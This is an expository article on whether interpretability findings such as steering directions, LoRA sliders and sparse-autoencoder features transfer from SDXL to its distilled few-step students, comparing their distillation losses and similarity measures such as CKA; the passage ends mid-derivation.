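# Representation similarity between teacher diffusion models and their distilled students

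## Teacher models, distilled students and what it means for a finding to carry over

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. SDXL, an open text-to-image model that Stability AI released in 2023, typically takes 20 to 100 steps. Each step runs a network with billions of parameters, so developers use SDXL as a teacher to cut the number of steps. They start from its weights and train a student, or distilled model, that produces an image in one to eight steps. SDXL-Turbo, SDXL-LCM, SDXL-Lightning and SDXL-DMD2 are four such students, each trained with a different method.

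Researchers have learned to find patterns inside these networks that correspond to visible features, such as a smile or the texture of a tiger's coat, and to change the image by changing the pattern. Most of this work examines one model at a time, so it doesn't show whether a pattern found in the teacher corresponds to the same feature in the student, or whether changing it there has the same effect on the image.

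### From noise to image

SDXL denoises a compressed version of an image rather than its pixels, a design that *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced. An autoencoder first learns to compress an image $x$ into a smaller array $z = \mathcal{E}(x)$, called the latent, and to rebuild the image from it. For SDXL, an image of 1024 × 1024 pixels becomes a latent with 128 × 128 positions.

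Training takes a clean latent $z_0$, picks a timestep $t$, and mixes in Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

$$z_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\, z_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The number $\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 at the lowest timestep to nearly 0 at the highest, so $t$ measures how noisy the latent is. SDXL's schedule has 1000 timesteps. The denoiser $\epsilon_\theta$ receives $z_t$, $t$ and the prompt $c$, and training minimises the squared error between the true noise and its prediction, $\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\|^2$.

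A prediction of the noise is also a prediction of the finished picture, since the equation can be solved for the clean latent:

$$\hat z_0 = \frac{z_t - \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}$$

At high noise this estimate is a blur, because squared error is lowest for the average of all the clean latents that could lie behind the noise. The sampler, the procedure that runs generation, therefore moves only part of the way towards $\hat z_0$ and calls the denoiser again at a lower timestep. Each such move is a *step*, and a *timestep* is a noise level, so a 50-step run visits 50 of the 1000 timesteps. A one-step student has to produce a sharp image in a single call.

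The prompt enters through cross-attention. Text encoders turn it into a list of vectors, one for each token (a word or part of a word). Every position in the image array then computes a query $Q$, every token supplies a key $K$ and a value $V$, and the layer returns

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt d}\right)V$$

where $d$ is the length of the key vectors. The softmax turns the query–key matches into weights that sum to one, so each position receives its own blend of the tokens' values. A position where a mouth is forming can draw mostly on the word "smiling".

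SDXL's denoiser is a U-Net, which has a path that shrinks the array, a bottleneck, and a path that enlarges it again, with connections that carry fine detail from the first path to the second. In *SDXL*, Podell, English and colleagues (2023) gave it 2.6 billion parameters, three times as many as its predecessors, and put most of the attention layers at low resolution. The highest-resolution level has none, the next has two per block, and the lowest has ten per block. In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) count 11 transformer blocks with cross-attention in this network and label them by position. Four labels recur in the literature: down.2.1 on the shrinking path, mid.0 in the bottleneck, and up.0.0 and up.0.1 on the enlarging path. Users of these models had already nicknamed down.2.1 the "composition" block and up.0.1 the "style" block.

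Most newer image generators use a transformer instead of a U-Net, as the survey *Image Generation Models* (2026) describes. A diffusion transformer cuts the latent into patches and passes them as tokens through a stack of similar layers, without the U-Net's shrinking and enlarging paths.

One more piece of the sampler matters for everything about interventions. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained a single network both with the conditioning input (for a text-to-image model, the prompt) and, some of the time, without it. During generation they ran it both ways at every step and exaggerated the difference:

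$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \varnothing) + w\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \varnothing)\big]$$

Here $\varnothing$ is the empty prompt and $w$ is the guidance scale. At $w=1$ the formula reduces to the ordinary prompted prediction; larger values give images that fit the prompt better and vary less. Ho and Salimans write the same rule as $(1+w)$ times the prompted prediction minus $w$ times the unprompted one, so the $w$ used here equals theirs plus one. Podell and colleagues generated their sample images with 50 steps and a guidance scale of 8, which takes 100 U-Net evaluations per image, two per step. SDXL-Turbo uses no guidance by default.

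### Directions, adapters and dictionaries

An activation is the vector of numbers that a layer computes at one position for one input. In block down.2.1, one pass of SDXL-Turbo produces a 16 × 16 grid of activations, each with 1280 entries.

The simplest way to intervene is to add something to that vector. Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, recorded a U-Net's bottleneck activations while it generated a smiling face and again while it generated an unsmiling one. They subtracted the second set from the first and added a fraction of the difference to the activations of a third face as it was being generated, which made that face smile. The edit is $h^{\text{edit}} = h + \gamma v$, where $v$ is the steering direction and $\gamma$ is the strength, one fifth in their illustration. Their $v$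 contains a separate vector for every step of generation. A one-step student can use only one of those vectors, so applying the edit to it requires choosing which.

An adapter changes the weights instead. LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, devised for language models, freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

$$W' = W + \alpha BA$$

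If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, where the small number $r$ is the rank. (This $\alpha$ sets the strength and is unrelated to the noise schedule's $\alpha_t$.) For example, if $r = 1$, $B$ is the column $(1, 2, 0)$ and $A$ is the row $(3, 1, 4)$, their product is a 3 × 3 matrix with rows $(3,1,4)$, $(6,2,8)$ and $(0,0,0)$. Six numbers determine all nine entries, and every row is a multiple of $(3,1,4)$. The reduction is greater for larger matrices. A 1280 × 1280 matrix has 1,638,400 entries, while a rank-4 LoRA for it has 2 × 4 × 1280 = 10,240, or about 0.6 percent as many.

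The product also shows how an adapter differs from a steering vector. The matrix $A$ computes $r$ quantities from an input $x$, and $B$ adds $r$ fixed directions to the output, scaled by those quantities. What a LoRA adds therefore depends on the activations it receives, whereas a steering vector adds the same thing for every input. A LoRA could fail in a student either because $A$ receives inputs unlike those it was trained on or because the student responds differently to what $B$ adds.

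Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) introduced Concept Sliders, which are LoRAs that each control one attribute. To make a smile slider, one could take the model's noise prediction for "person", shift it by a multiple of the difference between its predictions for "smiling person" and "frowning person", and train the LoRA to reproduce the shifted prediction. After training, larger values of $\alpha$ strengthen the attribute and negative values reverse it.

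Both methods need someone to name the attribute beforehand. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, looks for the attributes itself. It learns to rewrite an activation $h$ as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. An encoder computes how strongly each entry is present, and a decoder rebuilds the activation:

$$s = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{act}}\big), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,s + b_{\text{pre}}$$

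The $b$ terms are learned offsets. Training minimises the reconstruction error $\|h - \hat h\|^2$ while keeping most entries of $s$ at zero. Surkov and colleagues enforce this sparsity directly with a $\sigma$ that keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. One of their dictionaries has 5120 entries for activations of length 1280, and only ten entries are active at any position.

Each dictionary entry is a feature. A row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ determines when the feature is active, and a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, called the feature's vector, is what it contributes to the activation. Adding this vector to the activation turns the feature up, and subtracting it turns the feature down. The dictionary's explained variance is the fraction of the variation in the activations that it reconstructs.

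### What counts as validating a feature

Surkov and colleagues judge features by specificity, sensitivity and causality. A smile feature is specific if it is active only where there are smiles, sensitive if it is active wherever there are smiles, and causal if turning it up in a neutral face makes the face smile. Researchers can check specificity and sensitivity by observing the model, but they have to intervene to check causality, because a feature can be specific and sensitive without being causal.

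The clearest demonstration comes from language models. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) describe a feature in Google's Gemma 2 that was reliably active on the word "primary". Turning it up moderately did nothing useful, and turning it up further made the model repeat "school". Another feature made the model write fluently about hair, though none of its strongest triggers were words about hair. Features that scored well both as detectors and as causes were rare. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) address the same concern for image models in *D-Scope*. After each intervention, they measure how much better the target region matches the requested description and how much the rest of the picture has changed. A direction that adds a smile but also replaces the background would do well on the first measure and poorly on the second.

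A proposed smile direction should also be compared with random vectors of the same length, since any sufficiently large push will change an image. This control is easy to run, and Haas and colleagues used it for the directions they found by principal component analysis, which picks out the main axes of variation in the activations. Random vectors of matching size barely altered the faces, and larger ones ruined them.

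### Three claims about one smile

When we compare a teacher with its student, "the student keeps the teacher's smile feature" can mean any of three things.

A finding can carry over from teacher to student in three senses. The first is *resemblance*, where the two models compute similar activations given the same noisy latent, timestep and prompt. To test this, record the activations in both models and compare them. The second is *the same effect*, where a direction, adapter or dictionary feature that, for example, adds a smile in the teacher also adds one in the student, at a comparable strength and with comparable side effects. To test this, intervene in both models and compare each result with that model's own unaltered image. The third is *the same use*, where the student, without intervention, activates the feature as often as the teacher does and at the same stage of generation. To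 test this, run each model from noise to image and count how often the feature activates at each stage.

Suppose a researcher has computed a smile direction $v$ in the teacher by averaging activations over many smiling and unsmiling portraits. The cases below are invented but mathematically possible.

A student's representations can resemble the teacher's even if adding the same vector $v$ affects their images differently. Smiling and neutral portraits may separate along $v$ just as cleanly in the student, while distillation has altered the later layers that turn $v$ into a mouth. Even if those layers are identical, the total effect of $v$ could differ. The teacher receives $v$ fifty times, guidance multiplies any change $v$ makes to the gap between the prompted and unprompted predictions, and later steps can correct a partly formed smile. The student receives $v$ only once. A high similarity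 score can also miss a difference in direction. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), a common score, compares only the pattern of similarities among inputs, so rotating all of the student's activations leaves it unchanged. In two dimensions, for example, rotating the teacher's activations by 90 degrees could produce a student that represents smiles along $(0,1)$ instead of $(1,0)$. The CKA score would be perfect, but adding $(1,0)$ to the student's activations would do something other than produce a smile.

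A finding about smiles can also carry over when the similarity score is low, because a smile accounts for only a small part of the information in an activation of 1280 numbers. The student's activations may differ from the teacher's in hundreds of ways related to sharpness, contrast or noise level, which lowers the score, while the one direction that controls the smile still works.

Sameness of use is the easiest claim to overlook, because a student can pass both of the other tests without using the feature as the teacher does. Suppose that, for the prompt "portrait of a woman" and without intervention, the teacher produces a smile from 40 of 100 random starting noises and the student from 90. Their activations can still agree on matched inputs, and adding $v$ can still make either model produce a smile. Timing can also differ without affecting either test. The teacher's smile feature might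 become active a third of the way through generation, while a one-step student has no later stage at which to introduce it. Conversely, a student could match the teacher's 40 smiles in 100 but represent them along a different vector, in which case the use is the same but the teacher's $v$ is useless in the student.

In *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models*, Gandikota and Bau (2025) use evidence for one of these claims to support another. They transfer adapters trained on SDXL, including a smile slider, to its students, and transfer the students' adapters to SDXL. This tests effect, but they conclude that distillation preserves the representations of concepts, which is closer to a claim about resemblance. The inference is reasonable, since it would be odd for a LoRA to work in a network that had reorganised everything the LoRA depends on. However, a working adapter does not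 show which of the student's internal patterns it works through. Gandikota and Bau treat the student's loss of variety as a further puzzle, which concerns use.

The distinction matters in practice because researchers often study the fast model. Surkov and colleagues say that SDXL-Turbo was convenient to analyse because it is compact and takes few steps, and the activation counts support this. One-step images for 1.5 million prompts gave them 384 million activation vectors per block. The same prompts on SDXL, with 50 guided steps and a grid four times as large, would give about 154 billion. They trained their dictionaries on the student and then tried them on the teacher. Xu and colleagues did the same with newer diffusion transformers, training dictionaries on the one-step SANA-Sprint and reusing them on its teacher, SANA. Transfer goes from teacher to student when someone trains a slider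 on SDXL and wants to use it in a faster model.

These people need different things from the transfer. An artist with a slider needs only the same effect in the second model. Someone who wants to use a feature as a detector, as Xu and colleagues do with one that indicates nudity in generated images, needs it to be active on the same content in both models, whether or not it can steer anything. An auditor who studies a student to estimate how often its teacher uses a feature needs both models to use it equally often, which neither a high similarity score nor a working slider can show.

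## What distillation changes and what the student inherits

A student's activations could resemble its teacher's because the training loss pushed them towards the teacher's, or because the student started from the teacher's weights and stayed close to them. SDXL-Turbo, SDXL-LCM, SDXL-Lightning and SDXL-DMD2 all keep SDXL's U-Net and start from its weights, but their losses differ, so we need to look at each loss to see which explanation applies.

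### How the four SDXL students learn

Sauer, Lorenz and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Diffusion Distillation*, developed the method behind SDXL-Turbo. They add noise to a real image at one of four timesteps, the highest of which is pure noise, and the student estimates the clean image $\hat x$ in a single call. The loss has two terms:

$$L = L_{\text{adv}}(\hat x) + \lambda\, c(t)\,\big\|\hat x - \hat x_{\text{teacher}}(\hat x_t, t)\big\|^2$$

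The adversarial term $L_{\text{adv}}$ comes from a discriminator, a second network that learns to distinguish the student's images from real ones while the student learns to produce images that the discriminator misclassifies. The discriminator consists of small trainable layers on top of DINOv2, a frozen image-recognition network. For the other term, Sauer and colleagues add fresh noise to the student's estimate to get $\hat x_t$, which the frozen teacher denoises. The loss trains the student to bring its estimate closer to the teacher's version. The factor $c(t)$ weights the noise levels, and $\lambda$ is 2.5. The teacher never receives the noisy image that the student started from, so it only corrects the student's finished picture. The student runs without guidance and works at 512 × 512 pixels.

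Sauer and colleagues also tested which parts of the method matter, using a smaller student based on Stable Diffusion 2.1. They measured image quality by FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images (lower is better), and agreement with the prompt by CLIP score (higher is better). A student that started from pretrained weights reached an FID of 20.6, while one that started from random weights collapsed, with an FID of 293.6. Dropping the teacher's term from the loss raised FID only to 20.8 and lowered the CLIP score from 0.319 to 0.315. In this test, the student benefited far more from the pretrained weights than from the teacher's term in the loss. The runs lasted only 4,000 iterations, so a random start might succeed with much longer training.

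Sauer and colleagues also independently varied the model a student started from and the model that corrected it. Students that started from Stable Diffusion 2.1 had an FID of 20.6 when Stable Diffusion 2.1 corrected them and 21.3 when SDXL did. For students that started from SDXL, the FIDs were 29.3 and 28.4. FID therefore depended mostly on the starting weights, although Sauer and colleagues conclude that the student adopts the characteristics of the correcting model. The correcting model did affect the CLIP score, which rose from 0.314 to 0.325 for students that started from SDXL when SDXL replaced Stable Diffusion 2.1 as the corrector. SDXL fills both roles for SDXL-Turbo, as *Structure-Semantic Co-optimized Latent Diffusion Model for Fast Visual Anagram Synthesis* (2026) also describes.

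SDXL-LCM has no discriminator. Luo, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Consistency Models*, start from the fact that a sampler that adds no new noise along the way takes each starting latent along a fixed path to a clean one. All points on a path share an endpoint, so a student that predicts the endpoint should give the same answer anywhere on the path. The loss compares its answers at two nearby points:

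$$L = d\big(f_\theta(z_{t+20},\, t+20,\, w,\, c),\; f_{\theta^-}(\hat z_t,\, t,\, w,\, c)\big)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the student's predicted endpoint, $d$ is a distance such as squared error, and $\theta^-$ is a slowly updated average of the student's own weights. The teacher supplies only the guided step from $z_{t+20}$ to $\hat z_t$. The formula for $f$ returns its input unchanged at the lowest timestep, so the student first learns the correct endpoint for nearly clean latents. Training predictions at neighbouring timesteps to agree then extends this to noisier latents, up to pure noise.

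Luo and colleagues sample training timesteps from across the schedule and a guidance scale $w$ between 3 and 15 (2 to 14 in their notation). The student receives $w$ as an extra input, encoded as a vector and added to an embedding the network already uses. The new weights start at zero, so the student's network initially computes what the teacher's does. Their experiments used Stable Diffusion 2.1, and SDXL-LCM applies the method to SDXL.

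*SDXL-Lightning* (Lin, Wang and Yang, 2024) trains the student to reach in one step the point the teacher reaches after several. The first stage cuts 128 steps to 32 with a squared-error loss, and it is the only stage that applies guidance, at a scale of 6. One call to the student then replaces four guided teacher steps, or eight U-Net evaluations. The 32-step student becomes the teacher of an 8-step student, and the process repeats for four steps, two and one. Every later student therefore learns guided behaviour from a teacher that already has it in its weights.

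Squared error gives blurry images below eight steps. Lin and colleagues attribute this to capacity, because a network that runs dozens of times in a row can represent a more complicated function than the same network running once. After the first stage they use a discriminator instead, and the student minimises

$$L = -\log D(z_t,\, \hat z_{t'},\, c)$$

where $z_t$ is the latent it starts from and $\hat z_{t'}$ is where it lands. The discriminator learns to tell the teacher's landing points from the student's. Since it also receives $z_t$, it can reject a latent that looks plausible but doesn't follow from that starting point. This demand turned out to be too strict. The teacher's layout sometimes changes abruptly between two similar noises, and students that couldn't change as sharply produced conjoined heads and bodies. Lin and colleagues therefore finish each stage with a discriminator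 that doesn't receive $z_t$. They report that the student still follows the original path to a great extent.

They publish separate weights for each number of steps. They trained the one-step and two-step students at timesteps 250, 500, 750 and 1000, though a one-step student uses only timestep 1000 to generate an image from scratch. They also trained the one-step student to predict the clean latent instead of the noise, because predicting the noise left artefacts.

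The recipe for SDXL-DMD2 drops the requirement that the student follow the teacher's paths. Yin, Gharbi and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Distribution Matching Distillation for Fast Image Synthesis*, train the student so that its images as a whole have the same distribution as the teacher's. They rely on the score, the direction in which a noisy latent becomes more probable most quickly. A denoiser already provides it: as *Efficient Hybrid Distillation* (2026) explains, the score is approximately the predicted noise with its sign reversed, divided by the noise level. Frozen SDXL provides the score for the teacher's images. A second diffusion model, which Yin and colleagues keep training on the student's outputs, provides the score for the student's images. They add noise to an output $\hat z$ and push it along the difference:

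$$\Delta \hat z \;\propto\; s_{\text{teacher}}(\hat z_t, t) - s_{\text{student}}(\hat z_t, t)$$

Suppose one number, such as brightness, described an image, and both models' values followed bell curves with a variance of 1, the teacher's centred on 0 and the student's on 2. At a value $x$, the teacher's score is $-x$ and the student's is $2-x$. The teacher's score minus the student's is $-2$ everywhere, so training lowers every output. Once the curves coincide, the difference is zero, regardless of which noise produced which image.

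The four-step student works at timesteps 999, 749, 499 and 249. In training, as in image generation, each step after the first starts from the student's own earlier output with noise added. The teacher's score uses a guidance scale of 8, so that setting is built into the student's weights. Yin and colleagues also add a discriminator trained on 500,000 real images. When they removed the score term and kept the discriminator, FID improved from 19.3 to 13.8, but the CLIP score fell from 0.332 to 0.307 and the images looked worse. They point out that a discriminator alone offers no natural way to include guidance. The teacher therefore matters considerably more in this loss than it did in the test of Turbo's method, and much of what it adds is the effect of guidance.

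The one-step version differs in two ways. Yin and colleagues first trained it briefly to reproduce the teacher's images from 10,000 specific noise samples. They also set its timestep input to 399, even though its input latent is pure noise, because this removed blocky artefacts.

### Why the starting weights matter most

None of these losses contains a term for the student's hidden activations. Three of them use the internal features of a separate network that processes the student's output. Turbo's discriminator uses features from DINOv2, and DMD2's uses features from the bottleneck of the second diffusion model. Lightning comes closest to an exception because its discriminator starts as a copy of SDXL's shrinking path and bottleneck. This may favour outputs that produce SDXL-like features when SDXL processes them, but it does not directly constrain the activations the student used to compute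 those outputs. The discriminator's weights also change during training.

A loss on outputs can't determine how a network arranges its hidden units. For example, suppose a small network computes two hidden values, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and returns $3h_1 + 5h_2$. Swapping the two hidden units along with their output weights leaves the output unchanged for every input, so any loss on the output is the same for both versions. But a steering vector $(1,0)$, which adds 1 to the first unit, raises the output by 3 in the original network and by 5 in the swapped one. If a student's first unit still does what the teacher's first unit did, that is probably because the student started from the teacher's weights and training didn't push the unit to change.

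The learning rate and the number of updates give a rough limit on how far training could have moved the weights. Yin and colleagues trained their four-step DMD2 student for 20,000 updates at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$, using an optimiser that changes each weight by at most roughly the learning rate per update. No weight can have moved much more than 0.01. Luo and colleagues trained LCM for 100,000 updates at $8\times10^{-6}$, which allows a movement of 0.8. A layer with 1280 inputs typically has weights of around 0.03, so only the DMD2 limit is informative. Actual changes are normally far smaller than the limit because successive updates partly cancel, but measuring them requires comparing the weights directly.

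Distillation has to change the model somewhat, because a one-step student must produce a finished image at a noise level where the teacher predicts only a blur. Lin and colleagues inspected the feature maps of their one-step student and found that most of the generation happened in the upsampling path of the U-Net. They give no measurements, but the observation suggests that a student may stay closer to its teacher in some blocks than in others.

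The losses also differ in how closely they tie the student to the teacher's sampling path. Turbo, LCM and DMD2 students estimate the clean image at each step, then add noise to it and estimate again. Lightning's multi-step students move to the next point on the teacher's path. Lin and colleagues argue that repeated jumps to the clean image change a model's behaviour more and make it less compatible with existing LoRAs. They give this as a reason for their design but don't compare LoRAs across the methods. If they are right, existing LoRAs should transfer better to Lightning than to the other three.

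Newer methods still train on outputs. *pi-Flow* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) changes the student's last layer so that one call predicts a whole stretch of the path, then uses a squared error to match the direction of movement along it to the teacher's. Its students for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, also start from the teacher's weights.

### Students with fewer layers

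Developers can also make a model faster by shrinking it. *Progressive Knowledge Distillation Of Stable Diffusion XL Using Layer Level Loss* (2024) describes two smaller versions of SDXL, SSD-1B and Segmind Vega. In speed tests, both still ran for 25 steps at a guidance scale of 9, but SSD-1B took 2.2 seconds per image and Vega 1.6, compared with 3.1 for SDXL. *BK-SDM* (2023) similarly shrinks Stable Diffusion, and KOALA shrinks SDXL. Unlike SDXL-Turbo, these students change the network and keep the course of generation much the same.

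SSD-1B's distillation loss works at the level of layers, as the paper's title indicates. A high similarity score for such a student would partly confirm that training met its objective, but it would be weak evidence about whether representations survive distillation when the loss does not target them.

Chavhan, Chadwick and colleagues (2026), in *NanoFLUX*, give a detailed example with a diffusion transformer. They compressed the 12-billion-parameter transformer of FLUX.1-schnell, itself a few-step student, to about 2 billion parameters. They began by reducing the number of attention heads, the parallel attention computations within a layer, from 24 to 16. Besides matching the final output, they matched the average output of the heads in every layer:

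$$L_{\text{features}} = \sum_{l}\left\|\frac{1}{24}\sum_{h=1}^{24} o^{\,l,h}_{\text{teacher}} - \frac{1}{16}\sum_{h=1}^{16} o^{\,l,h}_{\text{student}}\right\|$$

Here $o^{\,l,h}$ is the output of head $h$ in layer $l$. The loss directly trains the student's average head output to match the teacher's, but it doesn't require individual heads to match. If two teacher heads output 1 and 3, a student with a single head that outputs 2 has zero loss, though it matches neither teacher head. The student's 16 heads also began as copies of the teacher's first 16, so a match between individual heads could come from the starting weights, and a match between averages could come from the starting weights or the loss.

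Later stages also removed the correspondence between layers. Chavhan and colleagues shortened each head's output from 128 numbers to 96, then merged a run of 15 similar blocks into one by averaging their weights, which reduced the depth from 38 blocks to 24. A steering vector for the tenth teacher block has no single matching block in this student, and it may also have the wrong length because of the change in width. A researcher has to choose which blocks to compare and learn a conversion between them, so the result depends partly on those choices. The smaller model also needed 10 steps where its teacher needed four, so a distilled model doesn't always take fewer steps than its teacher.

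### The lineage of FLUX.1-schnell

The teacher of the four SDXL students is known, but it is less clear which model FLUX.1-schnell was distilled from. Schnell, which takes one to four steps, and FLUX.1-dev, which takes many, are the two open models in Black Forest Labs' FLUX.1 family of diffusion transformers. Chavhan and colleagues write that the company first released dev and then made schnell from it by step distillation. Other descriptions name the closed model FLUX.1-pro as schnell's teacher.

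The company's statements suggest that schnell was distilled from pro rather than dev, but they don't settle the matter. Black Forest Labs (2024) announced all three models together on 1 August 2024, so dev did not come out before schnell. The announcement describes dev as "directly distilled" from pro. The README for Black Forest Labs' *FLUX* code calls pro "the base model", dev the "guidance-distilled variant" and schnell the "guidance and step-distilled variant". The plainest reading is that both are variants of pro, but the README's description of schnell would also be correct if it was distilled from dev, since it would still have gone through both kinds of distillation.

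Black Forest Labs names schnell's training method, latent adversarial diffusion distillation, on the model page, but does not name the teacher. The method's discriminator uses features from a pretrained latent diffusion network, according to the survey *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration* (2026), but this does not identify the teacher. Outsiders also cannot compare schnell's weights with pro's, because the company offers pro only as an online service.

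Until Black Forest Labs says otherwise, it is safer to treat dev and schnell as separate students of pro. If a slider trained on dev works on schnell, both models probably kept something from pro, which would be indirect evidence that distillation preserves it. If the slider fails, either model could have moved away from pro, so the failure would be weak evidence about what schnell kept.

Even if dev is the teacher, it is an unusual one. It imitates the effect of guidance in a single pass, and Chen and colleagues found it less robust to unfamiliar inputs than a model with ordinary guidance. They had to modify their training procedure to use dev as a teacher.

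### What a comparison has to control

The distillation recipes introduce several differences between SDXL and its students that can affect a similarity score or the result of an intervention, even where the underlying representation is the same.

| Model | Pixels per side | Timesteps in training | Guidance | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 1024 | All 1000 | Second pass at each step | None |
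| SDXL-Turbo | 512 | Four, including 1000 | No second pass | Pure noise at the top timestep |
| SDXL-LCM | 1024 | Across the schedule | Scale is an input | Extra guidance embedding |
| SDXL-Lightning | 1024 | 250, 500, 750 and 1000 for the one- and two-step students | Scale 6, in the weights | Separate weights per step count; one-step student predicts the clean latent |
| SDXL-DMD2 | 1024 | 999, 749, 499 and 249 for the four-step student | Scale 8, in the weights | One-step student receives timestep 399 with pure noise |

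Resolution is the easiest of these to overlook. At their usual settings, SDXL has four times as many positions in each layer as Turbo, and each covers a smaller part of the picture. Running both at 512 pixels makes the grids the same size but takes SDXL away from its intended resolution, and running both at 1024 does the same to Turbo. A result that holds at both resolutions is more convincing than one obtained at only one.

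Two models at the same timestep can still receive different inputs. At timestep 499, SDXL normally receives a latent it has partly denoised itself, while DMD2's four-step student receives the clean latent it estimated at timestep 749, with new noise added. A comparison should give both models the same latent, such as a real image with a known amount of noise. That input may still suit one model better, because Turbo learned from noisy real images while DMD2's four-step student learned from noisy versions of its own images. DMD2's one-step student receives pure noise with timestep 399, so SDXL can't be given an exact match without going outside its training, which never included that combination. If SDXL receives the noise with timestep 999 instead, the two models have different inputs.

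A smaller mismatch occurs at the start of generation. Lin and colleagues note that SDXL's training schedule leaves a trace of the image in the latent even at the highest timestep. Their students and Turbo are trained on pure noise at that timestep, whereas SDXL receives pure noise only when generating images.

Guidance makes it unclear which teacher activations to compare with the student's. The sampler combines only the final predictions of SDXL's two passes, so no layer holds activations for the guided prediction. A student with guidance in its weights computes a single set of activations for its guided prediction. The teacher's prompted pass is the natural comparison, but its activations should differ somewhat from the student's even if cutting the steps changed nothing. For LCM, the experimenter also has to choose and report a value for the guidance input, since changing this value can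 alter the student's activations while the latent, timestep and prompt stay fixed.

The training images matter too. Lin and colleagues kept only sharp images larger than 1024 pixels, and required an aesthetic score above 5.5 for those from one of their two sources. Yin and colleagues also used prompts and images from a collection selected for visual appeal. Some of the change in a student may therefore come from further training on attractive pictures rather than from the reduction in steps. The right control is a copy of SDXL trained further on the same images with the original denoising loss. If that copy differs from SDXL as much as the student does, distillation isn't the cause of the difference.

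## Measuring how similar two models' activations are

To compare SDXL with one of its students, a researcher can record both models' activations in the same block, using the same latents, timestep and prompts. Each model's activations form a table with one row per input and, in many blocks, 1280 columns. Several scores can reduce the two tables to one number, but they can disagree completely because each is unaffected by different changes to the activations.

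### From cosine similarity to stitching

Cosine similarity compares the two models' vectors for the same input:

$$\cos(x,y)=\frac{x\cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. It ignores length, so a student whose activations were all half as long as the teacher's would still score 1. It also assumes that each entry of the vector means the same thing in both models. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2025) point out in *Circuit Distillation* that coordinates in different networks are arbitrary, so the cosine similarity between the networks' activations needn't mean anything. It is more informative for the four SDXL students, because they start from the teacher's weights and therefore the teacher's coordinates.

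An offset common to all inputs can inflate cosine similarity. The vectors $(100,1)$ and $(100,-1)$ have a cosine of 0.9998, although their second entries have opposite signs. If the first entry is always about 100, only the second distinguishes inputs. Subtracting each model's average activation before computing the cosine removes the offset.

Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, makes that subtraction and then compares the similarities among inputs. Let $X$ hold the teacher's activations and $Y$ the student's, with one row per input and the average removed from every column. Linear CKA is

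$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Each entry of $Y^\top X$, divided by the number of inputs, is the covariance between one student coordinate and one teacher coordinate. The numerator adds up their squares, and the denominator keeps the result between 0 and 1. Wadhwa and colleagues write the same score using $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$, which contain the dot product of every pair of inputs. In that form, it's easier to see that CKA is high when the images that are similar to each other in the teacher are also similar to each other in the student. The score ignores rotations, constant offsets and uniform changes of scale.

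With image models, the researcher also has to decide what counts as a row. If a row is a whole image, CKA compares images with each other but not the parts within an image, a limitation that *Teachers Do More Than Teach* (2021) describes. Giving every position its own row lets CKA make both comparisons.

Procrustes alignment finds the rotation or reflection $R$ that brings the teacher's activations $X$ closest to the student's activations $Y$, by minimising $\|XR-Y\|_F$. The remaining distance measures the mismatch that no rotation or reflection can remove. Regression alignment allows any matrix $W$ instead and reports how much of the variation in $Y$ it predicts from $X$. This also ignores stretching, so a feature that the student had shrunk to a hundredth of its size could still count as fully present. Both methods can convert a steering direction from a row vector $v$ in the teacher to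 its counterpart in the student, $vR$ or $vW$, though using the converted vector is no longer direct transfer. Since $W$ has 1.6 million entries for activations of length 1280, the researcher should fit it on some inputs and test it on others.

Model stitching tests whether one model can use the other's activations. The researcher runs the first model up to a chosen layer, passes its activations to the second model's remaining layers, and examines the output. Some versions train a small conversion layer between the two models, which could be partly responsible for a good output. Stitching also misses anything that the chosen measure of output quality doesn't capture. For example, a stitched model could produce excellent portraits but no longer be able to control smiles. In a U-Net, the researcher must also decide which model supplies the skip connections, which carry activations from the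 downsampling path to the upsampling path, bypassing the bottleneck.

An experiment similar to stitching suggests that cosine similarity can predict compatibility. *Boomerang Distillation Enables Zero-Shot Model Size Interpolation* (2025) initializes a student with every fourth layer of the language model Qwen3-4B-Base, trains it, and then replaces student layers with the corresponding blocks of teacher layers. The outputs of student layers 0 and 4 to 11 had high cosine similarity to those of their teacher blocks, and replacing these layers changed performance predictably. Layers 2 and 3 had low similarity, and replacing them made performance worse.

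### How a similarity score can be wrong about a direction

Two small examples show why none of these scores can establish that a steering direction transfers. Suppose the activations have two coordinates and the teacher represents smiling along $(1,0)$.

The first is the 90-degree rotation mentioned earlier, which turns an activation $(a,b)$ in the teacher into $(-b,a)$ in the student. Then $Y=XR$ for a rotation $R$, and

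$$Y^\top X=R^\top X^\top X,\qquad Y^\top Y=R^\top X^\top X R$$

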